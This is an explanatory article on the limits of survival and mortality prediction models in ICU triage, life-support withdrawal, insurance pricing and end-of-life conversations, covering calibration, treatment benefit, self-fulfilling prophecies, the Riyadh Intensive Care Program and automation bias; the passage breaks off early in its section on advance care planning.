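# Limits of Survival Prediction in Clinical Triage, Insurance and Immigration Decisions

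## What a survival prediction says about a patient

A survival model uses statistics or machine learning to estimate how likely a person is to be alive at a stated time, from data such as age, diagnoses and blood tests. Doctors use these estimates to tell patients what to expect and to choose treatments. Health authorities have used them, or simpler scores in their place, in rules for allocating ventilators and donor organs. Life insurers use them to price policies, and some immigration authorities consider forecasts of an applicant's future health. The output is similar in all these settings, usually a percentage. Whether it can support a decision depends on how the model produced it and what the decision-maker needs to know.

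### From past patients to a probability

Developers build a survival model from the records of past patients. For each patient the records hold a set of characteristics, written x, and a survival time T, which runs from a fixed starting point, such as admission to hospital, until death. From these the model estimates the survival function:

S(t | x) = P(T > t | X = x)

A survival prediction gives the probability that someone with characteristics x lives longer than time t. Plotted against t, this probability starts at 1 and falls. The time chosen for reading the curve is called the horizon, and the curve's value at that time is the patient's predicted survival.

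Which of two patients is more likely to survive can depend on the time horizon. A frail 88-year-old with a broken hip may be more likely than a 30-year-old in septic shock to be alive in 28 days, but far less likely to be alive in five years. Some models estimate outcomes only at fixed horizons instead of a full survival curve. The CRASH models for traumatic brain injury, an example in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025), estimate the risk of death within 14 days and the risk of death or severe disability at six months.

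Records of past patients are nearly always incomplete. If a patient moves away or the study ends before they die, the record shows only a date on which they were still alive. Statisticians call such a patient censored. For example, in a study of one-year survival with ten patients, two die in month 3, four leave alive in month 6, and one of the remaining four dies in month 9. Dropping the four who left gives a survival rate of 50%, since three of six died, while counting them as survivors gives 70%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the oldest and most widely used method of its kind according to *K-Survival Means* (2026), counts each patient for as long as they were observed. Eight of ten survive past month 3 and three of the four still in the study survive past month 9, so it estimates one-year survival at 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%.

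That figure is right only if the four who left would have fared like the four who stayed. If they left because they were dying and went home to their families, 60% is too high. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate survival models, distinguishes three cases. Leaving may have nothing to do with survival, the recorded characteristics may explain the link, or something unrecorded may drive it. The data alone generally cannot show which case holds, so the modeller has to argue for an assumption.

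To predict a survival curve for patients with particular characteristics x, rather than a group average, a model has to relate x to the risk of death. The Cox proportional hazards model multiplies a baseline hazard (the rate of death at each moment among those still alive) by a factor that depends on x. Doubling the hazard squares the survival probability, so if baseline survival at five years is 80%, a patient whose characteristics double the hazard has a predicted five-year survival of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Machine-learning models can fit more irregular patterns, but they produce the same type of output.

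A survival prediction estimates the proportion of similar patients who will be alive after a given time. Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor might explain a five-year death risk of 0.3 by saying that, of 100 people with the patient's characteristics, you would expect about 70 to be alive after five years. The prediction does not show whether this patient will be one of the 70.

Which patients count as "similar" also depends on the characteristics that the developers included. A 60-year-old smoker with diabetes belongs to the groups of 60-year-olds, smokers, diabetics and every combination of these, and each group has its own death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) concludes that a person has no single true risk, and points out that valid tools can give the same person very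 different figures. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) accepts that the figures differ but argues that this is not a problem, because one can pick a method whose predictions prove accurate for the groups one cares about. That seems a good answer for an insurer, who deals in groups, but it is less comforting to a patient who loses a hospital bed because of one defensible figure when another, equally defensible, would have secured it.

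### Getting the order right and getting the rate right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks those who die above those who live. Suppose a model gives five patients these risks of dying within 28 days:

| Patient | Predicted risk of death | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | lived |
| 2 | 20% | lived |
| 3 | 30% | died |
| 4 | 60% | lived |
| 5 | 80% | died |

The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who lived, in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. The model orders five of the six pairs here correctly and fails on patients 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives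 1.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates, and five patients are too few to judge it. Lillelund and colleagues describe a model that gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of surviving the next year, when only 50 do. That model is badly calibrated, but its AUROC would not show it. Dividing every risk in the table by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, although the predicted number of deaths falls to 0.2 when two occurred. Conversely, a model that gives all five patients the average risk of 40% matches the overall death rate exactly but does not distinguish between them.

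Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on the decision. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources*, argue that rationing needs discrimination far more than calibration. When a hospital has ten ventilators, the cut-off depends on capacity rather than a particular level of risk, so the hospital needs to know only how patients rank by risk. They compare this to waiting in line, where it makes no difference whether the person in front arrived two hours or two seconds earlier.

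To set premiums, an insurer needs accurate death rates, even if its model already ranks customers correctly by risk. Suppose it sells 1,000 one-year policies, each paying 100,000 euros on death, to people with a predicted risk of 1%. Ignoring costs and profit, it charges each person 1,000 euros and collects a million, enough to cover the ten expected deaths. If twenty people die, it loses a million euros, however well the model ranked them. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) states the requirement as E[Y | π(X) = p] = p, meaning that among all customers who pay the premium p, the average claim is also p. The paper's data come from motor insurance, but the condition also applies to life cover.

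They also set a stricter test, which requires the equation to hold separately within groups defined by a sensitive characteristic such as disability. A model can pass the general test but fail this one. For example, if 200 people have a predicted risk of 30%, 60 may die, as predicted, but with 20 deaths among the 100 people in one group and 40 among the 100 in the other. An insurer using the model would then overcharge the first group and undercharge the second. The same flaw can distort a ranking. If a model overstates the risk of death only for disabled patients, they move down the list for a ventilator, even if the model ranks them correctly among themselves. Kent and colleagues' point about the line therefore holds only where the errors are spread evenly across groups.

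Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 72% relied on measures that did not fit the paper's own aim. Most often, the aim was accurate probabilities or times, but the paper reported the C-index, a ranking measure that extends the AUROC to survival times.

Models with similarly good AUROCs can also give the same patient very different risks. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected clot in a deep leg vein, using the same six predictors. The AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.84, yet one patient had a 3% probability of a clot under one model and 37% under another. Part of this variation came from two poorly calibrated models. The other three agreed much better but still put some patients on opposite sides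 of the 2% threshold at which doctors act. The study was about diagnosis, not survival, but models that predict death use the same methods.

### Prognosis and treatment benefit

A perfectly calibrated model with a perfect ranking can still send a ventilator to the wrong patient. So far the number has been a prognosis, a forecast of how the patient will fare. Whoever allocates a scarce treatment needs to know what difference the treatment makes. Treatment benefit is the gap between a patient's chance of survival with the treatment and without it:

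benefit(x) = P(T > t | x, treated) − P(T > t | x, untreated)

Suppose one ventilator is available for two patients.

| | Survival with ventilator | Survival without | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Patient B | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

Ranking by predicted survival on the ventilator gives it to A, and the expected number of survivors is 0.60 for A plus 0.05 for B, or 0.65. Ranking by benefit gives it to B, and the expected number is 0.50 plus 0.40, or 0.90. Over a hundred such pairs, ranking by benefit would save an expected 25 more lives. Better prediction would not have helped, because every figure in the table is accurate and the mistake was to rank by survival on the ventilator instead of by benefit.

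Treating the sickest first does not work either. A third patient, C, who survives with probability 4% on the ventilator and 2% without, has the worst outlook of the three but gains almost nothing from treatment. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) compare a rule that treats people whose expected outcome without treatment passes a threshold with one that treats people whose expected gain from treatment does. They grant that there can be good reasons to use the first rule, since helping the worst-off fits common ideas of need. But that is a moral choice that leads to worse outcomes overall, and they want institutions to make it openly.

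Ranking patients by predicted survival finds the right patient when nobody lives without the treatment, because benefit then equals survival with treatment. Kent and colleagues note that using poor prognosis as a reason to withhold intensive care rests on an assumption of this kind, usually unstated. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* proposes an algorithm that gives priority to patients with the highest chance of surviving and the shortest need for a ventilator, in order to save the most lives. This reasoning is sound for people who will certainly die without a ventilator, but it fails for intensive care beds when a good share of those turned away would recover on an ordinary ward. The *Israeli Position Paper* on triage during the COVID-19 pandemic asks doctors to compare the expected outcome with ventilation or intensive care to the expected outcome on the ward.

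The example also weakens the claim that rationing can do without calibration. Suppose a model gets A's figures right but gives B a 35% chance with the ventilator and 30% without. All four probabilities are still in the correct order (30, 35, 50, 60), but B's estimated benefit is now only 5 points, compared with A's 10, so A comes first. Ranking patients by benefit therefore depends on accurate probabilities, even where ranking them by prognosis requires only the correct order.

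A single probability is sometimes enough to decide on treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) gives two such cases. A patient whose risk is low without treatment may not need it, whatever its effect, and a patient whose outlook is poor even with treatment may reasonably go without it. The second case requires near-certainty, though. Kent and colleagues cite a definition under which an intervention is futile if it has failed in the last 100 cases, which lets a doctor be confident that no more than 3% of such patients would survive. They write that models fall far short of that certainty in almost every clinical setting.

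### Why patient records rarely reveal benefit

Nobody observes a patient's benefit from treatment, because only one of the two possible outcomes happens. Patient B either receives the ventilator or does not, and an analyst has to estimate the outcome of the other choice from other patients. Liu and colleagues set out two conditions, among others, for doing this properly.

The first condition is overlap, meaning that among people with the same characteristics, some received the treatment and some did not. In ordinary times doctors ventilate nearly everyone in B's condition, so the records contain almost no one from whom to estimate the 5%. The second condition is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got treated was as good as random. But doctors also respond to a patient's colour, breathing and family history, much of which never reaches a database. Kent and colleagues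 call reliable forecasts of outcomes both with and without treatment "almost impossible" without randomised data, which is why people so often use prognosis as a substitute for benefit.

Van Geloven and colleagues examine three common shortcuts, all of which mislead. One is to include the treatment in the model as a predictor and compare the predictions with and without it. The PREDICT model, fitted to the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and includes the use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, with a certain blood pressure and cholesterol ratio, it predicts a 15% risk if she takes the drugs and 11% if she does not. This is no reason for her to stop taking them, because people on these drugs probably have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the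 model leaves out.

Another shortcut is to study only treated patients. A review of models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine takes over work from the heart and lungs, covered 58 studies. All 58 used only patients who had received the therapy, which left out those whom doctors had judged unsuitable. Yet 11 of the studies had the stated aim of guiding the decision to start treatment.

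A third approach ignores treatment altogether, so the prediction describes survival under whatever care patients happened to get. A well-known model of pneumonia deaths, built to find low-risk patients who could safely stay at home, rated patients with asthma as low risk. They had probably done well because hospitals treated them intensively, and sending them home based on the prediction would have removed that treatment.

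A model can also underestimate a patient's chance of survival. If doctors gave up early on old and very ill patients, the records make those deaths look inevitable, and a model trained on those records can make self-fulfilling predictions. Records can also become outdated as practice changes. Kent and colleagues point out that care of ventilated patients was changing so quickly during the pandemic that data only a few months old could be misleading about who was beyond help.

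Randomised trials remove the main obstacle to estimating benefit, because chance decides who gets the treatment. But they are often small, and their strict entry criteria exclude many of the patients doctors later have to make decisions about. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) uses five trials to compare targeting by risk with targeting by estimated benefit. Targeting by benefit did substantially better when the estimates were accurate, which Sharma and Wilder simulated by giving the model part of the outcome data in advance. It usually still did better when they deliberately biased the estimates or gave extra weight to people at high risk. But the information that most of the trials had actually collected did not produce good enough estimates. The outcomes were income, spending, sore throats, headaches and test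 scores, so the result applies to allocating ventilators only by analogy. It suggests that the shortage of rich data is a bigger obstacle than the bias that worries most statisticians.

### Informing, ranking and triggering

A prediction can be used to inform a person, rank people against each other or trigger an action automatically, and each of these uses demands more of the prediction than the one before.

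A patient who asks about the future wants an accurate figure, so the prediction should be well calibrated and cover a period that matters to the patient. A forecast under usual care is a fair answer as long as the patient will receive usual care. In an earlier version of their paper, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) suggest reserving such models for psychological support and care planning as one way to avoid the difficulties with treatment.

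Patients may also want to know how certain the figure is. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, the CRASH tool estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability, with an interval from about 48% to 69%. Riley and colleagues argue that every model should provide such an interval. They quote a representative of patients with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, who looked back on a doctor's "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been. That doubt is reasonable, since reviewers rated 545 of 606 prognostic models for COVID-19 at high risk of bias.

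When a model ranks people, moving one person up moves another down. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call such decisions polar because one end of the scale leads to the result nearly everybody wants. A patient competing for a ventilator is better off with a high score than with an accurate one. Ranking also makes fairness between groups an issue, which it was not at the bedside, because a ranking by life expectancy favours the young over the old and, in COVID-19, presumably women over men. Kent and colleagues conclude that rationing calls for simple models that the public can inspect.

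Using a prediction to trigger an action requires a threshold. *When impact trials are not feasible* gives the hypothetical example of a model that directs doctors to prescribe a drug after acute kidney injury if the predicted risk of death is 30% or more. Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about harm. According to Van Calster and colleagues, operating on every woman with at least a 10% risk of ovarian cancer means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows how the benefit of using a threshold depends on calibration. Acting above the threshold is better than acting on nobody only if the observed rate of the event among people above it exceeds the threshold, and better than acting on everybody only if the observed rate among people below it is lower than the threshold.

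When a prediction is used to refuse or stop treatment, the serious error is a false prediction of death, in which the model marks a patient as going to die who would have lived. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated and marks only patients with a predicted risk of death of at least 90%, up to ten of every hundred marked patients would have lived.

In practice, the line between advice and automation is blurred. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* distinguishes assistive formats, which show the doctor only a probability, from directive formats, which also recommend an action. The literature it reviews suggests that directive formats change decisions more, though direct evidence was scarce, and that assistive formats leave more room for judgement. An automated decision takes effect without a person who weighs the case and can change the outcome, so nobody is there to notice that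 the patient with asthma had a low risk because of hospital care.

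## A computer rule that predicted death in intensive care

In the mid-1980s three researchers at the Riyadh Armed Forces Hospital in Saudi Arabia began using a computer to predict which intensive care patients would die despite treatment. Most survival models give doctors a percentage, but this software, later known as the Riyadh Intensive Care Program, either predicted that a patient would die before leaving hospital or made no prediction. The researchers hoped that doctors would one day use these predictions when deciding whether to continue treatment, so a false one could lead doctors to stop treating a patient who would have survived.

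### From daily scores to a prediction of death

The program started from the APACHE II score, which American doctors had developed for quality assurance to measure how ill a patient is. Patients collect points for abnormal measurements, such as blood pressure, temperature and blood sodium, and for coma, age and chronic disease. The original system scored patients once, on the day of admission. In *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis*, Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988) argued that a single score cannot reflect an illness that changes from day to day, and that neither doctors nor families would accept a major decision based on one. They scored each patient every day, using the day's worst values.

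They then raised the score for organ failure, because the risk of death grows with the number of failed organs and the length of the failure:

organ failure score = APACHE II score × (1 + c)

The coefficient c comes from death rates in an earlier study of more than 5,500 patients. On the first day of failure, one failed organ carried a death rate of 22%, which gives c = 0.022, and three or more carried 80%, which gives c = 0.080. A patient with an APACHE II score of 33 therefore scores 33.7 with one failed organ and 35.6 with three. That difference could decide the prediction, because the program used fixed thresholds:

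| Pattern | Rule for predicting death | Deaths predicted in the 1988 test |
|---|---|---|
| Very high at the start | Above 35 on day 1 | 10 |
| Borderline at the start | Above 31 and up to 35 on day 1, without a fall of more than 2.5 by day 2 | 4 |
| Sudden rise | A rise of more than 2.5 in one day, to above 27 | 22 |
| Slow rise | A gradual climb past 35 | 1 |

A patient whose score went from 25 to 28 overnight would get a mark, but one whose score went from 20 to 26 would not. After an operation or a serious complication of treatment, the program waited a day, because the underlying disease might not have caused the jump in the score. It also ignored the first two days for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, who arrive with alarming values and respond quickly to treatment.

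Chang and colleagues derived the thresholds from the score curves of 100 patients and tested them on the next 210, without letting the predictions influence treatment. The program predicted death for 37 of the 72 patients who died and for none of those who survived. The admission score alone, with the same cut-off of 35, would have predicted only seven of the deaths, so most of the correct predictions depended on following patients over time.

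The cut-off of 35 reflected local experience. No patient in Riyadh with a first-day score that high had survived, but in the American data used to develop APACHE II, 16% of patients who scored above 35 had. Chang and colleagues thought that a different mix of patients, or their own lenient scoring of coma, might explain the difference. They expected that other units might need higher thresholds and recommended validating the rule for at least a year in each.

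### How much a record without errors proves

*Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (Chang, Lee and Jacobs, 1989) compared the program with the staff it was meant to help. Two clinicians and the unit's nursing sisters assessed every patient daily as either "will die" or "outcome unknown", and nobody acted on the predictions. The staff's rate of false predictions of death was between 7.7% and 16.7%, while the program made none. Those percentages may come from small numbers, since one error in 13 gives 7.7% and one in six gives 16.7%.

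Chang and Bihari (1994), in *Outcome Prediction for the Individual Patient in the ICU*, report a later, larger validation on 831 patients whose clinicians did not see the predictions. The program predicted 109 of the 290 deaths (38%), again with no false predictions of death, and it made three-quarters of its predictions within a week.

Even after 109 correct predictions, the program could still make errors. If a share p of all the patients it marks would live, the chance of seeing no survivor among 109 marked patients is (1 − p)^109. A program that is wrong about 1% of the patients it marks would therefore have a 33% chance of a clean record of this length. The chance falls to 5% when p reaches 2.7%. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the true error rate after n cases without an error could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Kent and colleagues cite a definition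 of futility, failure in the last 100 cases, that relies on the same arithmetic and that the program had just met.

The result depends on which patients are counted in n. In 1988 Chang and colleagues had divided three by all 210 test patients and estimated the long-term risk of a false prediction at 1.4%. This is the risk that a newly admitted patient will be falsely marked. A family whose father already has a mark needs to know how often marked patients live. The rule marked 37 patients and made no errors, so dividing three by 37 shows that this rate could have been as high as 8%.

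The program did make errors when researchers ran it on more patients. In *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues (1992) applied it retrospectively to 1,155 patients admitted to a teaching hospital's intensive care unit over 17 months. The program identified 14.8% of the 209 deaths, about 31, but also predicted death for three patients who lived. Roughly 9% of the 34 or so patients it predicted would die therefore survived. The paper reports a specificity, the share of survivors not predicted to die, of 99.8%, although three errors among 946 survivors works out at 99.7%. That figure sounds almost perfect because it measures the three errors against all survivors instead of the 34 or so patients whose treatment would have been at stake.

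Chang and Bihari report that the program predicted death for 136 patients at Guy's Hospital in London, of whom 130 died. *Identification of Futility in Intensive-Care* (Atkinson et al., 1994) reports 131 deaths among 137 such patients in what appears to be the same series.

| Series | Patients | Deaths | Marked to die | Marked but lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation study | 831 | 290 | 109 | 0 |
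| Jacobs and colleagues | 1,155 | 209 | about 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Guy's Hospital | 3,498 | 555 | 136 | 6 (4%) |

With three errors in 34 predictions, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 24%. But if it had been 2.7%, the highest rate that fits the validation study, three or more errors would have occurred only about one time in 16, so something had probably changed. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the errors came late in their series and may have been related to a new antibiotic policy. The program's thresholds were based on the scores that patients had not survived under the care of the mid-1980s. If better antibiotics save more people with severe infections, a score of 36 no longer carries the same risk of death, but the program will keep predicting death for these patients until someone resets the thresholds. Jacobs and colleagues were unwilling to recommend the program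 for general use without a careful explanation of its significance and dangers.

Chang and Bihari also estimated how much money the program could save. Treating the 136 marked patients at Guy's after the day of the prediction cost £745,213, enough to treat 500 patients recovering from straightforward heart surgery. The estimate assumes that all 136 would have died the day after treatment stopped, so part of the saving comes from the six who lived.

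### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Jacobs and colleagues could count three errors only because doctors had treated the patients without seeing the program's output. If the doctors had stopped treatment whenever the program predicted death, the three survivors would have died and all 34 predictions would have been correct. This self-fulfilling prophecy also hides medical progress. If doctors stop treating everyone with a score of 36, nobody will find out that a new antibiotic could have saved some of them.

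Chang and colleagues responded to the problem in 1988 by arguing that doctors already stop treatment on the basis of experience, that these decisions are just as self-fulfilling, and that nobody can measure or reproduce the judgement behind them. They also pointed to the opposite danger, that doctors prolong a hopeless patient's dying and the family's distress. These are good arguments against forbidding the program and changing nothing else, but they do not explain how a hospital could check the program once doctors had begun to follow it.

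The usual measures of accuracy do not solve this, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the people it was helping.

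To illustrate the effect on accuracy with invented numbers, suppose that radiotherapy does not change survival among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours but raises it from 20% to 40% among 100 patients with fast-growing ones.

| | Predicted survival | Actual survival before, everyone treated | Actual survival after, only slow-growing treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% | 70% |
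| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Total deaths | | 90 | 110 |
| AUROC | | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, but the model's discrimination improves because the patients it ranked lowest now die more often. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved. If the hospital had instead started by treating nobody, then used the model to find and treat patients with fast-growing tumours, it would save 20 lives, but the AUROC would fall from 0.75 to 0.65. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that hospitals might then withdraw a model that was helping patients.

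A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the first case, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model with good calibration on past records keeps it after doctors start using the model only if, for every group of patients, the treatment stays the same or the change in treatment makes no difference to the outcome. In the example, the 40% prediction would have remained correct only if radiotherapy had been useless for fast-growing tumours. A model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has therefore not changed outcomes for any group, and they conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

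That conclusion is slightly too strong for intensive care. A model that stops only futile treatment leaves survival unchanged but still spares patients suffering and frees beds, which is what the Riyadh researchers wanted. However, such a model is hard to tell apart from a harmful one. A mark from the Riyadh program amounted to predicting a 100% risk of death. When nobody acts on the marks, 3 of the 34 marked patients survive, so the prediction is too high. But if doctors act on every mark, all 34 die and the prediction becomes exactly right. Good calibration after a model is introduced is therefore reassuring only if researchers also measured calibration beforehand, in patients whose treatment did not depend on the prediction.

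The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody. Intensive care is more complicated because doctors were already withdrawing treatment from some patients before they had any model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give randomly selected caregivers access to the model and then compare patient outcomes. They note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance, and that monitoring it cannot reveal this type of harm.

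### Patients who might have recovered

Most deaths of critically ill patients with brain injuries already follow a decision to withdraw life support. A review, *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, cites a study of several hospitals in which such decisions preceded 70% of deaths after severe traumatic brain injury (range 45% to 87%). The doctor's forecast appears to matter a great deal. According to *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, doctors withdrew ventilation, dialysis and drugs that support blood pressure more often when they put a patient's chance of surviving intensive care below 10%. Such forecasts were more strongly associated with limits on life support among patients who had not asked for limits and among those with less severe organ failure.

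Researchers have tried several ways to estimate how these patients would have fared with continued treatment, including asking experts. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 2,391 patients who were in a coma after resuscitation at a hospital in Pittsburgh. Of these, 1,431 died after the withdrawal of life support or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Groups of three or four specialists, from a pool of 38, reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

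In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. That figure depends on a low threshold and on the most optimistic expert. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in 227 cases. At least one put it at 10% or more in 203, and all of them put it that high in only 18. The median estimate was below 1%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and nobody could check their estimates against real outcomes. But they had trained in hospitals where treatment is commonly withdrawn, which may have made them too pessimistic. The finding is good evidence that some patients could have recovered, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

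Another method is to find similar patients whose treatment continued. Sanders et al. (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, did this for traumatic brain injury, with data from 18 American trauma centres. They calculated each patient's probability of having life support withdrawn, based on characteristics such as age and injury severity. They then matched 80 of the 90 patients who had died after withdrawal to patients with a similar probability who had stayed on life support. They could follow 56 of these matched patients for six months, and 31 died. More than 30% of the survivors regained at least partial independence. If that share holds for the 25 who were alive at six months, about one in seven of the 56 did so.

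This is probably an overestimate for the patients who died. The matched patients may have been better off from the start, if doctors and families continued treatment because they saw signs of hope that the database did not record. But outcomes also keep improving after six months. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), a hospital's summary of its own research, reports that more than a third of patients who were fully dependent three months after the injury were at least partly independent after two years. Shawn Eagle, who led the research, says that patients who recover well often do not follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, although treatment is often withdrawn within three days. Some patients with a high predicted risk under IMPACT, a widely used model for brain injury, later lived independently.

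The best evidence for today's forecasts comes from patients who were not taken off life support early. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest, excluding anyone taken off life support within the first four weeks. A year later, a third of them had recovered with moderate disability at worst. Doctors had tested their reflexes, brain waves, nerve signals and a blood marker of brain damage. None of the 16 patients with at least two bad results within 14 days recovered well.

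Timing made a large difference. Among patients who went on to recover, 18% had no pupil and corneal reflexes at their first test, but only 3% still lacked them at the last test within 14 days. In the first week, one of the 15 patients with two bad results later recovered well, but that patient had no bad results by the second week. Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients they had excluded because treatment was withdrawn early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly under continued care, so in these hospitals withdrawal seems mostly to have affected people who would not have recovered. Studies from South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal had little or no influence on the results, also found no errors when two tests agreed. With only 16 patients and no exceptions, however, the true error rate could still be as high as 17%, by the calculation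 used for the Riyadh program.

These studies suggest that forecasts based on several tests over two weeks are far safer than the early impressions behind many withdrawals. They do not reliably show how many patients die needlessly, which is also a problem for research. Taran, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes*, found that only 17 of 69 recent trials in brain injury reported how often doctors withdrew life support. In simulated trials, they assumed that between 2% and 20% of withdrawals involved patients who would otherwise have recovered well. Counting these patients as deaths changed the trial's conclusion about the treatment in a median of 22% of cases. In blinded trials it also made effective treatments look weaker than they were, so a drug could fail its trial because doctors withdrew life support from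 patients it would have saved.

### The case for automation

If doctors' forecasts are unreliable and self-fulfilling, a computer with a published error rate may seem the better choice. Its main advantage is that two patients with the same scores get the same prediction whoever is on duty. This could matter a lot, because in 48% of the cases the experts in Pittsburgh reviewed, some put the chance of recovery below 1% and others at 1% or more. One expert was more pessimistic than the middle of the group in nine of 12 cases.

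Consistency can also spread mistakes, however, because a program with outdated thresholds makes the same error in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor who misjudges the effect of a new antibiotic harms only some of their own patients. The claim that the program erred less than staff is also open to question. In the 1992 study, consultants had considered the outcome hopeless in 115 of the 209 patients who died, while the program identified about 31. Predicting death only in the most extreme cases leads to fewer mistakes than trying to identify most of the deaths, so a fair comparison would look at doctors and the program when both mark the same number of patients.

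The 1989 comparison suggests a more promising use for the program, as a check on doctors' predictions rather than a replacement for them. The staff and the program did not mark exactly the same patients. When Chang and colleagues counted only the staff's predictions that the program confirmed, there were no false predictions of death, but these joint predictions covered just 20% of deaths. Doctors in Riyadh used the program only once during the 1988 study, to justify continuing full treatment for a patient whose prognosis they had judged hopeless, and the patient survived.

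For some medical conditions, current systems rank patients much better than the old severity scores do. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an AI agent that chooses which of a patient's records to read and then estimates the probability of death. Eight hours after patients arrived in the emergency department, its predictions of death within 30 days had an AUROC of 0.87 across about 8,500 cases. On a sample of 72 cases, it did about as well as three intensive care clinicians, although it read roughly half of the records they had. It took about two seconds per case, compared with more than three minutes for a clinician. In intensive care patients with a brain haemorrhage, its predictions after 12 hours had an AUROC of 0.87, at least 0.15 higher than those of three established severity scores calculated after 24 hours.

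Ranking patients well by risk does not provide the near-certainty that stopping treatment requires. About a quarter of the agent's predictions of death or survival at 90 days were wrong. The strong results in brain haemorrhage also need careful interpretation, because many deaths from brain injury follow the withdrawal of life support. A model that predicts death from a brain scan may partly be predicting how doctors respond to such scans, and a high AUROC cannot distinguish this from predicting the course of the illness.

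Hospitals also cannot assume that doctors will catch the errors. In 1988 Chang and colleagues wrote that the program would be dangerous only if doctors blindly followed it. But people can accept a computer's output over other evidence without knowingly giving up responsibility, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Bao and colleagues showed the three clinicians the agent's predictions after they had made their own. The sample deliberately included many mistakes, with the agent wrong about 90-day survival in 33 of the 72 cases. The clinicians still rated its prediction as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews. Even if all 34 unfavourable ratings fell on wrong predictions, the clinicians would have accepted the agent's view in 65 of the 99 reviews where it was wrong.

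Deference is not the only explanation, since a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong and the clinicians had often made the same mistake. In 20 of the 33 cases, at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong. Shared errors are as dangerous to the patient as deference. Laws requiring human review, which become important when insurers use predictions, depend on the reviewer noticing what the computer missed. A doctor who reads the same records and learned from the same past deaths may miss it too, and if treatment then stops, the patient's death will make both appear to have been right.

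## Mortality predictions that prompt end-of-life conversations

Hospitals also use predictions of death to remind doctors to have advance care planning conversations, a gentler use than deciding when to stop treatment. In these conversations, a doctor asks a seriously ill patient what matters most to them and which treatments, such as resuscitation or more chemotherapy, they would want if they got worse. If the patient then lives for years, the conversation came early, but the patient has lost no treatment.

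Most people with cancer die without a documented end-of-life conversation, according to Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. One reason is that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. A survival model can supply a forecast, but it does not make the conversation easier, and doctors' reluctance to discuss prognosis is another reason. Pollack, in *Prognostication Scores*, cites a survey of internists in which about 60% found it stressful to give a prognosis, about 45% waited for the patient to raise the subject and 90% avoided being specific.

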